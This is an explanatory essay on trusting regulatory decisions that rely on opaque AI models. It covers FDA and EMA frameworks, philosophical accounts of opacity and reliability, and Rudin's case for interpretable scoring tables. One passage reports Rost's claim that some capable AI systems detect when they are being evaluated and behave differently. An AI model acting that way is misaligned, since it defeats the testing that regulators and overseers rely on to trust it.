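# Trust in regulatory decisions that rest on AI models no one fully understands

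## How AI enters regulatory decisions, and who does not understand it

Regulators are public bodies that decide whether a company may sell a drug, spray a pesticide or run a power station, and penalise those who break the rules. They have always relied on evidence from other people, such as laboratory results and inspection reports. Some of that evidence now passes through artificial intelligence (AI), computer models that turn inputs such as scanned images or bundles of letters into scores, categories or draft texts. Most current models learn their rules from examples. Nobody wrote those rules, and for the larger models nobody can work out what they are by inspecting the model. Regulators, lawyers, computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether a public decision can rest on such an output, and under what conditions.

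An AI-based regulatory decision is an approval, refusal, licence, finding or sanction that depends materially on a model's output. As a rough test, the dependence is material if a different output could have changed the decision or the reasons for it. This clearly includes a model that scores the biopsies in a drug trial, but not the spell-checker in an agency's word processor.

### From the company's file or the agency's own desk

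Companies bring AI into regulatory decisions when they submit evidence that a model helped produce. Trials of drugs for MASH, a liver disease in which fat buildup causes inflammation and scarring, often measure success by liver biopsies, and pathologists often disagree about how to score them. In 2025 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) qualified a tool called AIM-NASH that proposes the scores, which means the agency can accept evidence from the tool as scientifically valid in later drug applications. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025) qualified the same tool that December.

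AI also enters regulatory decisions through the regulator's own staff. A regional office of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is piloting generative AI to summarise public comments and draft the replies, according to Mondaq's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making*. The FDA has an AI assistant for its staff, named Elsa. In Britain, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) reports that each of its members, the competition, financial, data-protection and communications regulators, has given its staff AI productivity tools. *UK regulators expand generative AI use in oversight* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that by June 2026 generative AI was moving past pilots into regular use in these regulators' analysis, supervision and enforcement.

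According to Mondaq, the EPA says its comment tool is not the "principal basis" for any decision. That may well be true, but a decision can still depend materially on the tool. If the summary leaves out an objection, an official who reads only the summary never weighs it, and the decision may come out differently. Summarising tools are therefore relevant here whenever staff act on the summaries without going back to the letters.

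The operator is whoever runs the model and acts on or submits its output. When a drug company is the operator, the regulator is a separate body and can demand documentation on the model before accepting its output; EMA's opinion on AIM-NASH is 71 pages long. When agency staff use a model themselves, the agency is both operator and regulator, so someone else has to demand the documentation, perhaps a court or a member of the public making an information request.

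### Secrecy, lack of skill, and complexity

In 2016, Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons people fail to understand models: the owner keeps the model secret, the reader lacks the technical skill, or the model is too complex even for experts. A lot of later work builds on her division.

When a model is opaque only because its owner keeps it secret, disclosure solves the problem. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a program that estimates for US courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend. COMPAS is a fairly simple statistical model protected as a trade secret, and any reviewer with statistical training could assess it if the owner disclosed it. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) calls this "shallow" opacity. A bank that tells a customer "the system has decided" could often find out why, if it wanted to.

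An agency can remedy a lack of skill by training its staff or hiring people who already have the skill. But Wood and Rebera (2026) point out in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that a person may have every competence the task requires and still be unable to inspect a model because it has so many internal connections, particularly if the developer replaces it within months.

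*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gives the standard definition of epistemic opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at t, roughly the steps that bear on whether to believe the result. It is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X ever to know them all. Learning more can therefore remove opacity only when it is not essential.

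Read strictly, this covers many conventional models too. Humphreys had in mind simulations whose computations are too fast and too numerous for any group of people to reproduce, and an ordinary air-pollution model would presumably qualify. But the scientists who build such a model usually start from equations they can defend, whereas a trained network is not built from equations of that kind.

Müller prefers a later version by Durán and Formanek, in which a process is opaque to people who cannot survey the steps of its *justification*. A regulator might then have everything it needs without following the calculation, provided that test results can justify an output. Test results, however good, cannot do this if a justification has to consist of reasons about the case at hand.

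The hard cases for regulators are models that are opaque in the strong sense, meaning that even experts with full access cannot follow in useful detail how they get from input to output. COMPAS is secret but not opaque in this sense. Rost argues that the most capable systems make the problem worse because some of them detect that they are being evaluated and behave differently, so even full access to their internals does not resolve it. Rost was the only person who rated the six governance arrangements, and offers the pattern in those ratings as a hypothesis.

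### What there is to understand

It is usually an exaggeration to say that nobody understands a model. A person can know what data it learned from, what goes on inside it, why it gave a particular output, or the limits within which it works, without knowing the others. AIM-NASH is a useful example because so much about it is public.

According to EMA, the tool was trained on more than 100,000 annotations that 59 pathologists made on over 5,000 biopsies from nine large trials. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) describes one neural network that marks fat, inflammation, swollen cells and scarring pixel by pixel, and further networks that convert the spatial pattern of those marks into the scores pathologists use. Even with this design on record, experts cannot explain what the learned numbers in these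 networks jointly compute.

For each output, the pathologist sees an overlay that highlights where the software found scarring. The overlay does not show why the software scored the pattern as stage 3 rather than stage 2. Her job is to examine the tissue herself and accept or reject the score.

EMA knows the limits on the tool's use best, because it agreed them with the developer. The tool is for phase 2 and phase 3 trials in MASH, on slides from one model of scanner, with one central pathologist reviewing every score. The model is also "locked", meaning the opinion covers only its current state, and a major change may require a new qualification. But these limits reflect only what somebody thought to check. Wood and Rebera observe that users of an opaque system may not know which mistakes it could make, in which case they cannot set limits that prevent those mistakes.

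Different people also hold different parts of this knowledge. The developer's engineers know the data and the code, the pathologist knows liver disease, EMA's assessors know the validation studies, and a patient in the trial may know none of it. Müller describes opacity as a property of the relation between a person and a system.

The pattern is nearly the reverse for the EPA's comment summaries. An official can compare a summary with the original letters, which is a better check on a single output than the pathologist's overlay. But outside suppliers usually train these models, and an agency that buys one may know little about its training data and have only general benchmark scores to judge its limits by.

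### Scoring tables, classifiers and language models

The label "AI" covers all of these systems and some much simpler ones. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into five classes, separating them only where a technical difference changes what an official, an auditor or a citizen can do.

| Class | Where the rules come from | Example | Can experts follow the logic? |
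|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | Programmers write them | Florida's ACCESS benefits system | Yes, though thousands of interacting rules can defeat a reader |
| Glass-box | Training on data, with a simple method | Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Yes, by reading the weights |
| Black-box | Training on data for one task | Amazon's abandoned CV screener | No |
| General-purpose | Broad training, often by a supplier, then adaptation | New York City's MyCity chatbot | No, and the agency may not control the training |
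| Agentic | A general-purpose model that also takes actions | Estonia's Bürokratt, still in development | No, and its conduct unfolds over many steps |

A scoring table is hand-coded if a committee chose its points, and glass-box if a statistician fitted them to past cases. The Allegheny tool from Pennsylvania is glass-box. It uses logistic regression to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. This method gives each factor a fixed weight, and an auditor can read every weight. Large language models, which produce text, are general-purpose.

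Trained classifiers can be simple enough to understand fully or too complex for anyone to do so. *AI in Regulation*, the Ministry for Regulation's guidance for New Zealand's regulators, gives the example of a system that uses past compliance data to flag high-risk licence applications, and classes it as "predictive AI". Such a system could be a short regression or a deep network. An applicant's expert could check the regression line by line but could only probe the network from outside. That difference probably matters more for trust than whether the system makes predictions or generates text.

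Rystrøm and colleagues concede that the difference between glass-box and black-box models is a matter of degree, since no one can follow a regression with thousands of variables either. Strictly speaking, a model is interpretable only if it is simple enough for a person to trace each output by hand, and many glass-box systems would not meet that standard.

### Trust and reliance

Reliance is acting on an output as if it were correct. Something is trustworthy if it deserves reliance, whether or not anyone relies on it. Trust is the expectation that someone or something will perform as it should. Often one of these is present without the others. An official with two days left to review thousands of comments may rely on a summary she does not trust. The public may distrust a model that deserves reliance, or trust one that doesn't.

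An opaque model may still give more consistent outputs than the experts it assists. EMA, for example, accepted that AIM-NASH can make biopsy scoring more repeatable and reproducible. *How Can We Trust AI If We Don’t Know How It Works*, an essay Scientific American reprinted from The Conversation, argues that trust depends on predictability and shared norms, and that AI lacks both. The essay's inference from "unexplainable" to "unpredictable" is too quick. Its argument about norms is stronger, because the prospect of blame does not change how a model behaves. But that seems a reason to reserve trust, in the full sense, for the people and bodies around a model, and to ask only whether the model itself deserves reliance.

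Credibility is a narrower idea. It means trust, established by evidence, in a model's performance for one stated use. A model can be credible for scoring biopsies in trials but not for diagnosing patients in a clinic.

### What a decision needs

A decision may be bad even if the model it uses is credible for its task. Four requirements for a decision that deserves trust recur in this literature under various names: the decision is probably correct, the regulator can give reasons for it, the person it affects can contest it, and an identifiable person or body is accountable for it.

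When a model is opaque, people cannot check its decisions by reading its logic for bad rules, though the decisions may still be right. Amazon trained its CV screener on ten years of applications, and the software marked down CVs that mentioned women's colleges or sports. Rystrøm and colleagues note that an auditor could not have traced this bias to any single rule. The remaining way to check such a model is to test how it behaves, but how well that works depends on which cases the testers choose.

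Opacity more directly affects a regulator's ability to give reasons. When people ask why a regulator refused them, Müller argues, they want a justification, and describing how the computation caused the result does not provide one. The humans who used the system have to provide the justification, since nobody seriously expects the software to justify itself. The Ministry for Regulation's *Opportunities and risks* treats it as a warning sign when regulators cannot explain how an output informed a decision. An operator can produce a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the output made afterwards by a separate method or by the model itself. Such explanations are approximations, and a language model's fluent explanation of its own answer may not match the process that produced it.

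To contest a decision, people need something specific to dispute, such as a wrong input or a rule that should not apply. Even the mildest kind of opacity can prevent this. According to Rost, defendants cannot inspect COMPAS or contest its inputs, and can raise the matter only on general appeal, although the model is simple and only trade secrecy keeps it hidden. An agency can therefore use a model that its own experts understand and still leave applicants with nothing specific to dispute.

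Answerability looks the easiest to preserve because a law can name the responsible person, but that person may be unable to justify the decision. The Ministry for Regulation's guidance, *Organisational integration is key*, also assigns responsibility this way, keeping accountability with the organisation and the legally authorised decision-maker. Rost, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, sets three conditions for accountability: a competent body can see what the decision-maker did, demand a justification, and impose consequences. Naming a responsible official secures the consequences, but not the justification if the official can say only that "the model gave a high score". Rystrøm and colleagues warn of "moral crumple zones", where responsibility blurs among developer, supplier and agency. The person nearest the output may then be blamed, even if they had little control over it.

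People who agree on all four requirements still disagree about which of them an opaque model can meet and which matters most. Some think tested performance is enough, so a regulator may rely on a model it cannot follow if good evidence shows that the model does its stated job. This is roughly the approach of the FDA's credibility framework. Others think a regulator should insist on an interpretable model for serious decisions, where a mistake could ruin someone. A third group accepts any degree of opacity in the model, provided that the decision comes with reasons people can assess on their own merits. Still others think trust belongs with accountable institutions, whose inspections, liabilities and powers of correction can substitute for understanding the model. The arrival of AI in nuclear licensing makes this last view somewhat harder to defend.

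## The view that tested performance is enough

People who think tested performance is enough accept that explanations can be useful, for instance in finding faults, but they deny that a regulator needs one before relying on a model's output. They point out that regulators already accept many things, most notably medicines, on tested performance without requiring an explanation of how they work.

### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

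Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and doctors prescribed it for some seventy years before pharmacologists worked out how it relieves pain. Lithium has steadied the moods of people with bipolar disorder for more than half a century, and researchers are still unsure why. The philosopher Alex John London uses both drugs in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) to argue that medicine does not make explanation a condition of use. His argument runs roughly as follows:

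1. Doctors are right to use a treatment that careful trials have shown to work, even if nobody knows its mechanism.
2. Knowledge of causes in medicine is often incomplete, and plausible accounts of mechanism have often turned out wrong.
3. Where knowledge of causes is in that state, being able to explain a result matters less than being able to produce it and verify that it is accurate.
4. So it is a mistake to demand explainable models there at the price of accuracy, and the mistake could harm patients.

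The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Without it, a critic could agree that medicines sometimes lack an explanation and still want one as an extra safeguard. But explanations can mislead. In the 1980s cardiologists knew that irregular heartbeats after a heart attack often preceded sudden death, so they prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The reasoning was convincing, but when a large American trial tested the practice, patients on two of these drugs died at more than twice the rate of patients on a placebo.

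For regulators, lithium is the better of London's two examples. Aspirin came into use long before modern drug approval, so no regulator had to decide whether to approve it without knowing how it worked. The FDA approved lithium in 1970 based on clinical evidence. US law requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from well-controlled investigations, and a company can meet that standard without knowing how its drug works.

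The comparison is weaker than it looks because a drug trial measures what happens to patients, while a test of a model usually measures whether its outputs match some reference, such as the scores experts gave the same biopsies. The closest equivalent to a drug trial would be a study showing that decisions made with the model turn out better than decisions made without it, and companies run far fewer of those.

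London's conclusion also applies only to fields where people know little about the underlying causes. It gives a regulator little support in deciding whether a licence applicant meets the conditions in a statute, because a legislature wrote those conditions and anyone can read them. His argument also assumes that the opaque model is more accurate, which advocates of interpretable models dispute.

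### Justified belief without following the steps

London does not explain why test results should justify believing a model's output. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, whose account of opacity Müller prefers, offer an answer in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). Their view, computational reliabilism, is adapted from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. For example, someone who sees a bus coming is justified in believing that it is coming, even if she knows nothing about how eyes work.

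Durán and Formanek's first premise is that this holds for computer simulations as well as for eyesight. Their second is that people can show that a simulation is reliable without going through its steps. If both are true, a scientist can be justified in believing a simulation's result even when the simulation is essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense.

The second premise matters more to a regulator. On Goldman's account a belief can be justified although the believer has no idea that the process behind it is reliable. A regulator has to be able to show it. Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence:

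- verification and validation, meaning checks that the program computes what its makers intended and that its results match the world
- robustness analysis, which tests whether results hold up when modellers change their assumptions
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- the knowledge of the experts who build and judge the simulation.

Durán and Formanek were writing about simulations, and their argument is weaker for trained networks. Expert knowledge counts for less because the experts did not choose the rules the network learned, and a new network has no track record. Trust therefore has to rest mostly on validation, which is only one of the four supports Durán and Formanek relied on. In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), Durán and Karin Jongsma still applied the argument to medical AI, but they conceded that reliability justifies a doctor in believing an output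 without, by itself, justifying her in acting on it.

In 1998, Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed a well-known objection to theories of this kind, the generality problem, against Goldman. Suppose a model is right for 95% of adults but only 70% of people over eighty. When it scores a woman of 82, both figures apply to the process that produced her score, so it is unclear which one measures how reliable that process is. In practice, regulators fix the model's use in advance and ask for evidence about that use. This settles which figure the approval depends on, but the model can still be less reliable for some of the people the approval covers.

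### What people want interpretability for

Maya Krishnan goes further in *Against Interpretability* (2020) and argues that the demand for interpretable models is confused. She argues first that nobody has defined "interpretability" precisely enough to tell whether a particular technical feature of a model provides it. If she is right, a rule requiring interpretability would give companies and regulators nothing definite to check.

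Her second argument is that people who ask for interpretability usually want it as a means to something else, such as a justification for the output or an assurance that the model does not discriminate. There are often other ways to get those things, so treating opacity as *the* problem rules out good solutions before anyone has considered them. For example, an agency that suspects its licensing model of being unfair to small firms can compare the model's error rates for small and large firms. It needs records of what happened to the applicants, but it does not need to see inside the network.

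The first argument is weak against the narrow demand that a person be able to trace an output by hand. Whether a model meets that demand is a fairly definite question, and a short scoring table clearly does. The second argument is harder to answer, because reading a model's rules is often a poor way to find out what they do. An auditor can read the weight on an applicant's postcode and fail to notice that postcode stands in for ethnicity. Still, testing performance only works for aims that somebody can name beforehand and measure, and an error rate does not explain to a firm why it was refused.

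### The FDA's seven steps

The clearest official version of the view is the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It does not cover AI used to discover drugs or to do office work such as drafting the application. The agency acknowledges that how these models reach their conclusions may be hard to understand. Its remedy is "methodological transparency", meaning that the company describes in detail how it developed the model. None of the guidance's seven steps requires the company to explain individual outputs.

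In step 1 the company states the question it wants the model to help answer. The FDA illustrates this with a hypothetical Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital under observation for 24 hours after a dose, although the data showed that some were at low risk. The company now wants to send such people home, so its question is which participants are at low enough risk to do without inpatient monitoring.

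Step 2 defines the context of use, which is the model's exact role and scope in answering that question. The model's role here is to sort participants into low-risk and high-risk groups based on their laboratory values and other characteristics at the start of the trial. Its scope is the whole decision about who goes home, since the company proposes to use nothing else to make it.

Step 3 assesses model risk, which has two parts. Model influence is how much the model's evidence counts relative to the other evidence on the question. Decision consequence is how serious and how likely the harm from a wrong answer would be. Despite its name, model risk comes from how the model is used rather than from a defect in it, so the same software can carry high risk in one use and low risk in another. For Drug A, model risk is high because the FDA rates both parts high. The model alone determines where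 a patient spends the night, and a patient in the wrong place could die.

The agency takes its example no further, but the remaining steps apply to it too. In step 4 the company plans how it will establish the model's credibility, in as much detail as the risk warrants. For a high-risk model, the FDA may ask for a long list of details, including the architecture and parameters, where the training data came from, who labelled them, and how the company guarded against a model that merely memorises its examples. The test data should be independent of the development data, for instance from a different trial or health system. Every performance estimate should come with a confidence interval. If a person will work with the model, the company should test the two together.

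In step 5 the company carries out the plan, and in step 6 it reports the results, including any departures from the plan. Step 7 is to decide whether the model is adequate for its context of use. If it isn't, the company can bring in other evidence so that the decision depends less on the model, test more rigorously or add development data, introduce controls, change its modelling approach, or revise or give up the proposed use.

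According to a footnote in the guidance, the FDA based steps 1 to 3 on a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers for physics-based models of medical devices. The agency kept the standard's way of grading risk but applied it to models with no foundation in physics. It uses the long list in step 4 as a substitute for that foundation.

### Still a draft

The guidance is not binding, and finalising it would not make it so. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) invited comments by 7 April 2025, and in July 2026 the US health department's database still listed the FDA document as a draft. No final version seems to have appeared by mid-November 2026, when the FDA (2026) described a regulatory framework for AI as "a key priority". Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported that the commissioner and the chief AI officer had both left, raising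 doubts about how quickly the agency's plans would proceed. Companies were already using AI before the draft was issued. According to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, the agency's drug centre had experience of over 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023.

In January 2026 the FDA and EMA jointly issued ten principles of good AI practice in drug development. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Updates For The Life Sciences Industry Q1 2026* (2026) lists them. Several closely match the draft: a risk-based approach, a clear context of use, risk-based performance assessment, and management of the model over its life cycle. The main contribution of these is that the European regulator has now endorsed the same ideas. Other principles, such as "human-centric by design" and "clear, essential information", have no direct counterpart among the seven steps. None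 of the ten headings is interpretability or explanation.

### The inpatient case in numbers

The FDA gives no figures for Drug A, so the ones here are invented. Suppose 10,000 patients take the drug and 200 of them (2%) suffer the reaction. The model flags 95% of the people who will suffer the reaction (its sensitivity) and clears 80% of those who will not (its specificity).

| | Suffer the reaction | Do not suffer it | Total |
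|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and kept in hospital | 190 | 1,960 | 2,150 |
| Cleared and sent home | 10 | 7,840 | 7,850 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The low-risk group contains 7,850 people, and ten of them will have a life-threatening reaction at home. That is about 1 in 785, compared with 1 in 50 among all the patients. The company avoids 7,850 nights in hospital. Of the 2,150 patients it keeps in, only 190, or about 9%, have the reaction, so most would have been fine at home.

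These figures show why a regulator needs more than one measure of performance. The model classifies 80.3% of patients correctly. A rule that sent everyone home would be correct for 98%, but it would miss all 200 patients who should not be sent home.

They also show why the agency wants confidence intervals. If the company tested the model on 2,000 patients, only about 40 of them would have had the reaction. Catching 38 of the 40 gives a sensitivity of 95%, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly lie between about 83% and 99%. In the full group of 10,000, that range means between three and 33 people would be sent home in danger.

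Testing can supply these numbers, but neither testing nor knowing how the model works can settle whether they are good enough. If every patient stayed in hospital, as in the earlier trials, none of the ten would be at home when the reaction came. Someone has to decide whether avoiding 7,850 hospital nights is worth that risk. The draft calls for stricter performance criteria for high-risk models but sets no threshold, so the company and the agency have to decide case by case.

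### Adding an independent test

A company that cannot show that the model is good enough on its own can make the decision to send patients home depend less on it. Suppose the company adds a blood test shortly after the dose and sends patients home only if the model and the test both indicate low risk. Suppose also that the test, which is invented too, has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the model's. The test then catches nine of the ten patients the model missed, leaving one at home in danger, but it also keeps in another 784 people who would have been fine. The number sent home falls from 7,850 to 7,057.

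The model can no longer clear anyone by itself, so its influence is lower. The decision consequence stays high, because the FDA wants companies to judge it without considering how they use the model. The company therefore has a good argument that the model risk has fallen from high to medium, which would reduce the evidence it must provide.

In the FDA's second example, a manufacturer uses an AI camera system to check that every vial of Drug B, an injectable drug, contains the right volume. The manufacturer also measures the volume independently in a sample of vials from each batch. The agency rates the consequence of a wrong volume as high, the model's influence as low because of the sampling, and the overall risk as medium.

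The blood test is the stronger safeguard, though, because it checks every patient the model would send home. Sampling would probably reveal a camera that misread a whole batch, but it could easily miss a single underfilled vial. It is just as important that a safeguard be independent of the model. If the blood test depended on the same laboratory values as the model, it might miss the same ten patients, and adding it would not really have reduced the model's influence.

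In an April 2026 warning letter to a drug manufacturer, the FDA wrote that an authorised person in the firm's quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) raises the question of how much review this requires, and suggests that a sensible standard would require less review of tools with better validation, but the FDA has not said so. As the letter stands, a person must clear the output of even an AI agent with an excellent record, so the FDA does not treat tested performance as enough everywhere.

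### Computer predictions of toxicity

Regulators accepted computer predictions in place of some laboratory work well before the current wave of AI. Toxicologists have long used models that predict a chemical's effects from its molecular structure. In 2004 the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on five principles for judging such models. Under the first four, a model should have a defined endpoint (the effect it predicts), an unambiguous algorithm, a defined range of chemicals it applies to, and appropriate measures of how well it fits known data and predicts new data. Under the fifth, it should have "a mechanistic interpretation, if possible".

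Defenders of tested performance can fairly point to the words "if possible". The OECD countries wanted an account of why a structure should be toxic, but were prepared to do without one if the other four principles were met. The second principle, however, counts against them. It was meant to make the algorithm transparent, so that others could see how it generated a prediction. A deep network with fixed weights is unambiguous in the sense that it always gives the same answer for the same input, but toxicologists in 2004 hardly had that in mind.

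The stronger precedent is ICH M7, a guideline on impurities in medicines that might damage DNA and so cause cancer. It comes from the International Council for Harmonisation, where drug regulators and the industry agree on common technical rules. Under M7, a company can assess an impurity with two complementary models. One uses expert-written rules to flag fragments of a molecule that chemists associate with mutations. The other is a statistical model trained on past test results. If neither model predicts that the impurity causes mutations, the company can treat it as posing no mutagenic concern without testing it in the laboratory. If either does, the company can test the impurity on bacteria. Experts may review the predictions in both cases.

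Regulators already let the outputs of two models replace an experiment, even where a mistake could expose patients to a carcinogen. But the models answer only one well-defined question, on which laboratories have accumulated decades of results. One of the models is a set of rules that a chemist can read, so M7 never requires anyone to rely on an opaque model alone. The experts' rules and the statistical model may still share mistakes, because both may derive from the same published experiments.

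The FDA is becoming more open to such evidence. National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026) describes a September 2026 rule that will count computer modelling as "nonclinical" testing, alongside animal studies. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the agency receives significant objections and withdraws it. Under a March 2026 draft guidance, a method without formal validation may still contribute if it suits the purpose and other evidence supports it. The draft also includes the question of whether the mechanisms in the model correspond to the relevant human biology. So for toxicity, the agency is still interested in why a method works as well as how often it does.

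### Models and inputs that change

The most serious objection to the comparison with medicines is that a medicine is a fixed substance. A lithium tablet made this year contains the same compound as the tablets in the original trials, so the old results still apply to it. Developers may update an AI model several times a year, and some models adjust themselves as new data arrive. Even a model that never changes can be used on cases unlike those in its tests, a problem known as distribution shift. Locking the model, as EMA did with AIM-NASH, prevents changes to the model but not distribution shift.

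Defenders can reply that medicines face the second kind too. An antibiotic's chemical formula stays the same while bacteria evolve resistance to it, and a drug tested on middle-aged people may act differently in very old people. Regulators therefore monitor medicines after approval, and defenders propose doing the same with models.

The FDA calls this life cycle maintenance and has developed the idea mainly for manufacturing, where a model may run for years. The manufacturer decides in advance which measures of performance it will track, how often, and what result will trigger a new test. It evaluates each change to the model and, if the change is large enough, repeats some of the credibility work, including retraining and retesting. It notifies the agency of changes that affect performance. The FDA expects closer monitoring where the model risk is higher.

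How well this works depends on how soon bad results become visible. Suppose new hospitals join the Drug A trial, their patients are older, and the model's sensitivity falls from 95% to 80%. The average number of patients who have the reaction at home then rises from one to four per 1,000. If the company investigates whenever it sees four or more such cases among 1,000 patients, it will raise a false alarm only about 2% of the time, but it will also miss the decline, by chance, in more than 40% of groups of that size. By the time it investigates, at least four people will already have had a life-threatening reaction at home.

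Monitoring suits Drug A because a reaction of that kind is hard to overlook. But an agency that refuses licences based on a model's score never learns how the refused firms would have behaved, so it cannot identify its wrongful refusals through monitoring.

The FDA is considering relying even more on monitoring for medical devices that use generative AI. According to *FDA In Flux* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, the agency's device centre published a discussion paper on these devices in August 2026. Exhaustive testing may be impractical for them, so the centre is considering assessing their competence roughly as health systems assess clinicians, then confirming it under realistic conditions. It is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval if there is more monitoring afterwards, such as repeated benchmark tests and clinicians' review of sampled outputs.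 A regulator that did this would rely less on proof that the model works and more on its own ability to notice when the model stops working and withdraw it in time.

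## The view that serious decisions need models people can follow

Monitoring a model after approval reveals its mistakes only once they have affected people. Some computer scientists would rather find those mistakes earlier, by reading the model's rules before anyone relies on it. The best-known defence of this view is Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin, of Duke University, argues that where a decision could seriously harm someone, the operator should use an interpretable model rather than an opaque one with an explanation attached. She accepts opaque models as a step in research, to find out what accuracy is achievable. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), she and David Carlson go further and doubt that any high-stakes decision requires a black box.

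### A decision traced by hand

One of Rudin's examples is a scoring table that predicts whether someone leaving prison will be arrested again within three years.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | +1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | +1 |
| Any prior arrest under a local ordinance | +1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

| Total score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
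|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A man of 23 with three prior arrests, none under a local ordinance, gets one point for having at least two arrests and one for his age, so his score is 2 and his predicted risk is 73.1%. If he shows that two of the arrests belong to another man with the same name, his score drops to 1 and his risk to 50%. He can work this out without an expert or any software.

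An algorithm called RiskSLIM chose the table's factors and points from data, although a committee might have drawn up something similar. It searches for the table that minimises *L* + λ*k*, where *L* measures how badly the predictions fit past cases, *k* is the number of factors in the table, and λ is the penalty for each factor. A higher λ gives a shorter table and usually a worse fit. The search is difficult because the points must be whole numbers, and there are far too many combinations to try one by one. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build such a table himself, whereas recent algorithms take minutes if the number of factors is moderate. A licensing agency could build the same kind of table for firms, with points for late filings or past violations.

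### Why an added explanation is not enough

Rudin's main objection to post-hoc explanations is that they are wrong in some cases, and the reader usually can't tell which. An explanation that matched the model completely would be equivalent to it, so the operator could discard the original. One that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%. Rudin concludes that people cannot trust such an explanation, and so cannot trust the model either.

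The last step is not justified, because someone who trusts a model for its test results never relied on the explanation, so a bad explanation gives her no new reason for doubt. The dilemma also does not rule out partial explanations that are accurate about what they cover, such as a proof that a model gives the same score whatever the applicant's sex. Finding out how far real explanations fall short requires experiments.

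Rudin's practical objections are stronger. Staff often have information that the model doesn't use, and they have to combine it with the model's output. COMPAS, a program that scores defendants by a secret method, takes no account of how serious the current offence is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who used the table above would see at once that it left out the seriousness of the current offence.

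Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error, compared with about 5% for a table with five entries.

The most important advantage of a readable model is that people can spot a rule that fits the data but would be disastrous in use. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, which could help hospitals decide whom to treat at home. One of the readable models predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals tended to send asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the model to send asthmatics home would have denied them that treatment. Doctors could see this rule and remove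 it. An opaque model trained on the same records could have learned the same rule, which would have made its predictions more accurate when tested on further records from the same hospitals.

In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a consultant describes a similar mistake in drug manufacturing. A client used a tool to rate the risk of production problems from written reports. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products, and it looked for words such as "sterile". At a packaging site whose reports lacked those words, it never rated a problem as high-risk, even when it should have. Staff approved the ratings one by one because each looked plausible. The tool had in effect learned a crude keyword rule that the quality team would hardly have approved if they could have read it.

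### What interpretability costs in accuracy

Interpretable models might do more harm than good if they were much less accurate. Rudin says they usually lose little or no accuracy on structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns such as age or income. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms her team tried on a fixed dataset differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Because the team could understand the results, they could correct faults in the data, which improved the predictions significantly.

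Her theoretical reason is that many different models usually fit a limited dataset almost equally well. She calls these models the Rashomon set and argues that a large set probably includes a simple model. This doesn't guarantee a simple model for any particular task.

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested the claim in 2018 on 7,214 defendants from Broward County, Florida. A logistic regression that used only age and number of previous convictions predicted new arrests correctly 66.8% of the time, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS and 65.2% for a more complex model with seven factors. Rudin reports that a list of three if-then rules also matches COMPAS on data from that county. But COMPAS is secret rather than complicated, so these comparisons are better evidence about whether secrecy improves accuracy than about whether interpretability reduces it. The seven-factor model is the better test, but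 every method was wrong about a third of the time, so the data may contain little that a complex model could use to do better.

The pneumonia study compared models using data on 14,199 patients. Each model's score is the chance that it ranks a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression scored 0.843, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, scored 0.846. An additive model, which gives each factor its own curve and sums the results, scored higher than both, at 0.854.

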